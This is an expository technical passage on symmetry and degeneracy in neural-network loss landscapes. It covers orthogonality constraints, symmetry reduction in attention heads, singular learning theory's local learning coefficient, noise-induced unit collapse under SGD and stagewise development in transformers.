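- **Learning without labels.** In a network trained on unlabelled photographs, 70% of the eigenvalues that measure variation in the last layer's features were below 10⁻⁵. A classifier that used those features reached 22.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The offset cut the share of tiny eigenvalues to zero and raised accuracy to about 32%. The layer before it gave 46.8%, so removing the symmetry closed about 40% of the gap.
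- **Products of weights.** In a regression problem that writes each coefficient as a product uᵢwᵢ, both standard training and fixing 30% of the weights ended with dead pairs, where uᵢ = wᵢ = 0. The offset avoided this.

### Perpendicular units

An orthogonality constraint forces the incoming weight vectors of a layer's units to have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other. No two units can then have the same incoming weights, and no unit's incoming weights can all be zero. A unit's outgoing weights can still all fall to zero, unless the next layer has the same constraint.

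Requiring weight matrices to be orthogonal greatly reduces a network's expressive capacity. A 128 × 128 weight matrix has 16,384 degrees of freedom, but an orthogonal one has only 8,128. A two-unit student with this constraint can't copy a teacher whose two units point 45 degrees apart, even though it has enough units. A ReLU network made entirely of orthogonal layers also can't increase the distance between any two inputs, so it can't double a number without an extra scaling factor.

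Imposing orthogonality only on the starting weights, or on fixed skip connections, avoids this cost because the trainable weights remain free. Orhan and Pitkow found that dense orthogonal skip connections worked slightly better than plain copying. They explain that when a unit is off, a copying connection passes a zero to its counterpart in the next layer, whereas a dense connection still passes on signals from the units that are on. Consistent with this, they measured that units in the dense version output zero less often through most of training.

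### Attention heads without symmetries

Transformers have a different kind of redundancy in their attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. A head turns each token's vector x into a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first token receives, and a fourth matrix, W_O, maps the result back to the space of x. The head's output therefore depends on the four matrices only through two products, W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V.

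François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, propose training these products directly. For token vectors of length 512 and a head of width 64, the four matrices have 131,072 entries. Inserting any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and its inverse into either product changes nothing, which accounts for 8,192 redundant directions, or about 6%. (François and Ravera count fewer, because for queries and keys they consider only a rotation shared by both.)

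Neither product can have a rank above 64. If training enforces that limit, the head can express the same functions as before. Without the limit, the two products are unconstrained 512 × 512 matrices with 524,288 entries in total, four times as many as the original matrices. François and Ravera point out that removing the limit creates a different class of models, so any improvement might come from the extra capacity.

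They report no experiments and claim no gain in speed. They also propose removing the part of each training step that runs along the symmetry directions. This would change nothing for plain gradient descent under the usual measure of distance, because the gradient is already perpendicular to directions in which the loss is constant. It could matter for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient. Merging factors might even slow training, since splitting one linear layer into two sped it up in *The critical slowing down in training diffusion models*.

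### Measuring degeneracy by volume

The best-developed case for keeping degeneracy comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models with non-identifiable weights. It measures degeneracy by how slowly a volume V(ε) shrinks as ε shrinks, where V(ε) is the volume of the weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum loss. If the loss is w², these settings lie between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4). Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first volume 100-fold but the second only tenfold.

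In general V(ε) shrinks as ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, where λ is the local learning coefficient. A lower λ means more degeneracy. When the directions contribute to the loss independently, each quadratic direction adds ½ to λ, each quartic one adds ¼ and each flat one adds nothing. If the loss is quadratic in all N directions, λ = N/2, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters.

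If we fit XXᵀ to a 2 × 2 matrix of rank 1 and X has one column, the loss is quadratic in both of its weights, so there are two effective parameters. A second column adds two more weights, but the loss is flat along one of the new directions and quartic along the other, so the number of effective parameters rises only to 2.5.

The Hessian doesn't capture this distinction. For the loss ½(uv)², all second derivatives are zero at the origin, which would suggest that no weight matters there. But V(ε) shrinks as ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ is ½ and there is one effective parameter, the same as at any other solution on the two crossing lines.

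The effective parameter count can also depend on how precisely the loss needs to be resolved. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a small c. The two terms are equal at w = c, so the weight behaves quartically at losses well above c⁴ and quadratically at losses well below it. They put the crossover at c^(1/4), which appears to be a slip. With c = 0.01, the crossover is near a loss of 10⁻⁸, so at any precision a real network is likely to need, the weight behaves quartically and counts as half a parameter.

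### Why volume favours simpler functions

Bayesian learning gives each weight setting a probability proportional to e^(−nL), where n is the number of training examples and L the loss, multiplied by a prior that matters little when n is large. The probability near a minimum comes mainly from settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum loss L*. Their volume is V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). The total probability of the region is therefore about e^(−nL*) × n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is

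nL* + λ ln n.

The region with the smallest value of this sum is favoured. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, but a λ that is lower by 5. With 1,000 examples, the complex solution's better fit lowers its sum by 10 relative to the simple one's, but its smaller volume raises it by 35, so the simple solution is favoured. With 10,000 examples, these effects are 100 and 46, so the complex solution is favoured. The switch happens at about 4,200 examples.

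"Simple" here means that a function needs few precisely set weights. In a wide network, a function that requires only a few units leaves most of the other weights partly or wholly free, so it has a low λ. The preference for simple functions arises without any explicit penalty on complexity. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing the model expected to generalise best, should use 2λ in place of the number of weights. Surplus weights then add much less to the criterion's complexity penalty than they would if each were counted in full, and exactly flat ones add nothing.

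These results describe Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. Gradient descent follows a single path and doesn't compare the volumes of different regions. To favour large regions, it needs something that moves the weights around, and noise is the obvious candidate.

### How noise draws training towards simpler networks

Portilheiro and colleagues calculated the long-run effect of independent noise on every weight, with a penalty on squared weights whose strength they let go to zero. For f(x) = uvx, the symmetry creates no preference among functions, but for a product of two square matrices, noise favours matrices of low rank. In ReLU networks it favours inactive units, whose weights can change without affecting the output. For a broad class of losses, this effect concentrates the probability on networks with almost zero output, which they call "heat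 death". The same pressure that favours simple functions can therefore destroy useful ones, although the calculation covers infinitely long training and a kind of noise that SGD doesn't have.

The noise in SGD can produce a collapse of its own, because it fades near a mirror along with the gradient. Let h be a small distance between two nearly identical units, in one dimension for simplicity. Each step multiplies h by 1 + ηg, where η is the learning rate and g varies randomly from batch to batch with mean μ and variance s². On average, the logarithm of h changes per step by about

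ημ − ½η²s².

If ηs² is greater than 2μ, the units merge, even though the average gradient pushes them apart.

If the variance for a single example is v, the variance for a batch of B examples is v/B. With η = 0.1, μ = 0.01 and v = 4, h grows by about 0.07% per step for batches of 64 but shrinks by about 0.15% per step for batches of 8. According to Ziyin and colleagues, a 2023 study by Feng Chen, Daniel Kunin and others found the same kind of collapse when the ratio of learning rate to batch size is high.

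### What happens in transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the learning coefficient during training. Because they couldn't compute volumes directly, they let the weights wander randomly from their current values, with a pull back towards those values, and measured how much the loss rose on average. The loss rises less in a more degenerate landscape.

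One study examined a language model with about 3 million weights and a smaller transformer, with about 50,000 weights, that solved regression problems from examples in its input. Plateaus in the estimated local learning coefficient divided the language model's training into five stages, most of which coincided with a change in what the model could do. It first learned which token tends to follow which, then common longer phrases. It then formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Other random seeds gave similar stages. In the regression model, Hessian statistics didn't show clear boundaries between stages.

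These measurements show that degeneracy and ability change together, but they don't establish that degeneracy is the cause, despite the paper's title. The coefficient is strictly defined only at a local minimum, and a network in training is rarely at one. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates by keeping the random walk close to its starting point.

### Trap or safeguard

Learning in stages fits both views of degeneracy. In Orhan and Pitkow's view, a network stuck near a singularity must escape before it can learn more. In the Bayesian view, a simple solution is right until there is enough evidence for a more complex one. The sum nL* + λ ln n suggests a way to reconcile them, because the solution that minimises it can change with the number of examples n. In the worked example, the same degenerate region is the better choice with 1,000 examples but a trap with 10,000.

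Label errors also affect whether removing redundancy helps. On Maleknia and Sato's noisy data, a network that left the long plateau did so by fitting the errors. In Ziyin and colleagues' experiment with unlabelled photographs, however, collapse discarded information that the classifier needed.

Ziyin and colleagues conclude that too much symmetry slows training and creates low-capacity traps, while a model with no symmetry may be more prone to overfitting. Neither effect appeared in their results on the standard CIFAR-10 task, where the test accuracy of an 18-layer residual network did not differ significantly with and without *syre* as long as the offset stayed below a fifth of the usual starting scale.
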